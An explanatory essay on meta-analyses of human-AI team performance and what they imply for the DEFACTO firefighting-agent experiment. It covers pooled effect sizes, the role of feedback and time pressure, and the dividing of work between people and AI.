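*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The search produced 5,126 papers. The 74 that met the criteria reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes (measured differences in performance). Each experiment had to report the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers excluded pure simulations, so the RIAACT runs with a simulated commander would not have qualified.

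The studies' results were pooled on a common scale, Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. Suppose a software-only team saves 200 buildings on average, with a standard deviation of 40. If adding a human has an effect of g = −0.23, the average falls by about 9 buildings.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did much better than the human alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). The researchers called beating the human alone "augmentation" and beating both the human alone and the AI alone "synergy".

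As Steyvers and Kumar (2024) pointed out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a person whose AI adviser is more accurate than they are can do better than they would alone by always following its advice. The person then adds nothing, and the AI might as well decide alone unless there are legal or ethical reasons to keep a human involved. A fire department that already has good software therefore needs the second comparison.

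### Who was stronger alone

The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI performed better alone. When the human was better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) but better than the human alone (g = 0.74). Adding the sizes of those last two differences puts the AI about 1.28 standard deviations ahead of the human, so people with AI advice closed a little under 60% of the gap. This estimate is approximate because the researchers pooled the two comparisons separately.

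Vaccaro and colleagues illustrated the pattern with an experiment by Cabrera and others, who kept the screen and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The figures fit that idea. If the human's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, someone who always knew which of them to believe would score about 88% on the review task and 95% on the bird task. Participants scored within 5 points of that limit on the bird task but 19 points below it on the review task.

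The overall average of −0.23 therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose. The averages for the two groups imply that it would have been about zero if the human had been stronger than the AI in 54% of the results. The pooled figure is a poor guide to any particular system, and the results varied far more than chance would explain.

The effect of combining people and AI also differed between decision and creation tasks, and the difference was statistically significant. The average effect was negative for decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and positive for creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image (g = 0.19). However, the creation average came from only 34 results, and the true effect could easily be zero. Assigning an engine to one of several fires is a decision task.

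In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

### Criticisms of the average

In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of an early draft objected to measuring average performance, because people supervise software in dangerous work to catch rare but very damaging errors. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted in the published paper that a human might be worth including for this purpose even if the AI is better on average. The objection also applies to DEFACTO, because the researchers counted buildings saved, so a commander who lost five houses while protecting a hospital would have lowered the score.

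Another criticism is that the participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 studies included conditions with such feedback.

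Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, combinations averaged −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice, at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. Explanations may help mainly when people can check whether the advice was right. However, only 24 results had both explanations and feedback, and no study varied only feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledged.

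They also cited a 2025 paper by Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who argued that some experiments gave participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. Poor results in such experiments are weak evidence of poor judgment.

Using the higher of two measured averages as the standard also introduces a small statistical bias. That average tends to be slightly too high, because chance helps make it the higher one. With 50 people behind each average, this bias would lower g by at most about 0.08, so it cannot account for the whole loss.

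### Newer systems

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate the strongest language models and mostly used systems that sort cases into categories. The results were already changing within the period covered. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since pooled experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents search for papers, select them and extract the numbers, and they plan to keep updating the results. Almost none of these studies were in their 2024 analysis.

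| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect sizes that include the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Compared with the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better party | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone is larger in the 2026 analysis, but the difference between the two analyses could be due to chance. The 2026 estimate also rests on only 54 experiments, because most researchers who test generative AI don't report how well it does alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20.

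One encouraging result from 2024, a gain of 0.46 over the better party when the human was stronger than the AI, looks weaker after newer experiments. In those, combinations beat the human alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was stronger. A stronger human is also the better party, so the 2024 gain has not clearly reappeared. Dividing the work was associated with better results compared with both the human alone and the better party. The researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

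The automated method adds some risk of error. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent from a different company agreed with 90% of the decisions based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers. That is reassuring about the numbers, but different AI models can make the same mistakes.

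Pooling helps less when there are few experiments. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies of clinicians, but only two could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy. They estimated that AI help multiplied accuracy by 1.59, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 32.74, which includes both a large drop and a large gain. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician did not always improve on the AI's performance.

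The main evidence that people and AI can do better together than apart comes from studies of conversation. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed 667 people's answers to questions in math, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, people got 55.5% right and the language model GPT-4o got 71%. People who could talk the questions through with GPT-4o did better than either. Even a weaker model that scored 39% alone raised people's scores by about 16 percentage points.

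Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to 1,621 people who had received the AI's advice and explanations but could not reply. They gained when the AI was right, and did worse than unaided people on every question it got wrong. The two sets of data came from different tasks and different AI systems, so conversation may not fully explain the contrast. GPT-4o is also far behind the best models of late 2026, and a model that answered nearly every question correctly would leave little for the person to add.

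If the 2024 pattern holds as AI improves, people will still do better with AI than without it, but on more and more tasks the AI alone will outperform the two together. Dividing the work between them could avoid this where people are still better at part of the job.

### DEFACTO in the same terms

In DEFACTO, A_T corresponds to the AI alone, and AH and A_TH are the human-AI combinations. H is the closest match to the human alone, although agents still drove the engines. The experiment therefore had all three arms that the 2024 analysis required. It would have failed the other criteria because it appeared 15 years too early and Schurr and colleagues did not report the spread of the scores.

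The table applies the two standards to the outcomes that Schurr and colleagues described in words.

| Engines | Did a combination beat H? | Did a combination beat both H and A_T? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes, A_TH did for all three volunteers | Yes, A_TH did for all three volunteers |
| 6 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 10 | Not stated | No for volunteers 1 and 3; not stated for volunteer 2 |

Volunteers 1 and 3 may still have met the easier standard with 10 engines, if letting the agents try first made A_TH better than H. An experiment that compared A_TH only with H could then have reported a success, even though teams of that size did best without the volunteer.

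These outcomes match the 2024 finding about relative strength. A_TH beat both the human and A_T with 4 engines, when the human was stronger, but not with 10, when A_T was stronger for volunteers 1 and 3. The stronger party varied by task in the meta-analysis, whereas in DEFACTO it changed for the same person as the team grew. The match is weaker evidence than five separate cases would be, because it comes from only three people.

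The drop between 4 and 6 engines has no equivalent in the pooled results. It is a difference between one strategy's results at two team sizes, and a combination of human and agents can get worse as the team grows while still doing better than either would alone.

### What carries over to firefighting

The losses in the pooled experiments probably had different causes from those in DEFACTO. In most of the pooled experiments, one person got advice from one system on a series of separate cases, and did badly by accepting wrong advice or rejecting good advice. DEFACTO's volunteers gave orders instead of weighing advice. A radiologist's mistake on one scan doesn't affect the next, but a commander who moves an engine to one fire takes it away from another. The pooled results therefore make it more plausible that a human can lower performance, but they aren't evidence that interference between commander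 and agents is the cause.

Lack of practice is also a less likely explanation in DEFACTO than in the pooled studies. The DEFACTO volunteers had far more practice than the typical participant in those studies, and they could watch buildings burn or survive. But this feedback was incomplete, because a volunteer who lost a building could not see whether the agents would have saved it.

Most of the pooled experiments also had no deadline. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment in which people compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. They followed the system more when they had the least time, which was also when it helped them most, but they did not match the system working alone at any speed. Hurried people in that task could fall back on the system's answer, but a hurried commander under H or A_TH has no such answer.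 Involving a slow human is therefore likely to do more harm at a fire than in the pooled experiments.

Some ways of combining people and AI depend on having separate cases. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of people and AI systems diagnosed more accurately than either alone, because their different mistakes canceled out. The analysis combined diagnoses that people and systems had made separately, so nobody had to decide whose advice to trust. A fire team could combine rankings of which fires matter most in the same way, but it would have to wait for the commander's ranking, and someone would still have to decide where each engine goes.

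Riedl and Weidmann's results give another reason to doubt using a short test under H to decide whether to involve a commander under A_TH. They found that skill at working alone and skill at working with AI were related but separate. Even at the upper end of their estimates, at least 38% of the variation between people in skill at working with AI could not be predicted from their skill at working alone. If the same is true of commanders, it would be safer to test them under the strategy they will use.

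*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human–AI teams, finds that giving the AI more autonomy can help or harm a team, depending on how the team shares control, how smoothly control passes between the person and the AI, and whether the person can keep track of events. These features distinguish AH from A_TH, and both meta-analyses average over systems that handled them in very different ways. A pooled analysis for firefighting would need experiments with human-only, software-only and mixed arms at several team sizes. Few experiments on robot or agent teams have included even the software-only arm.
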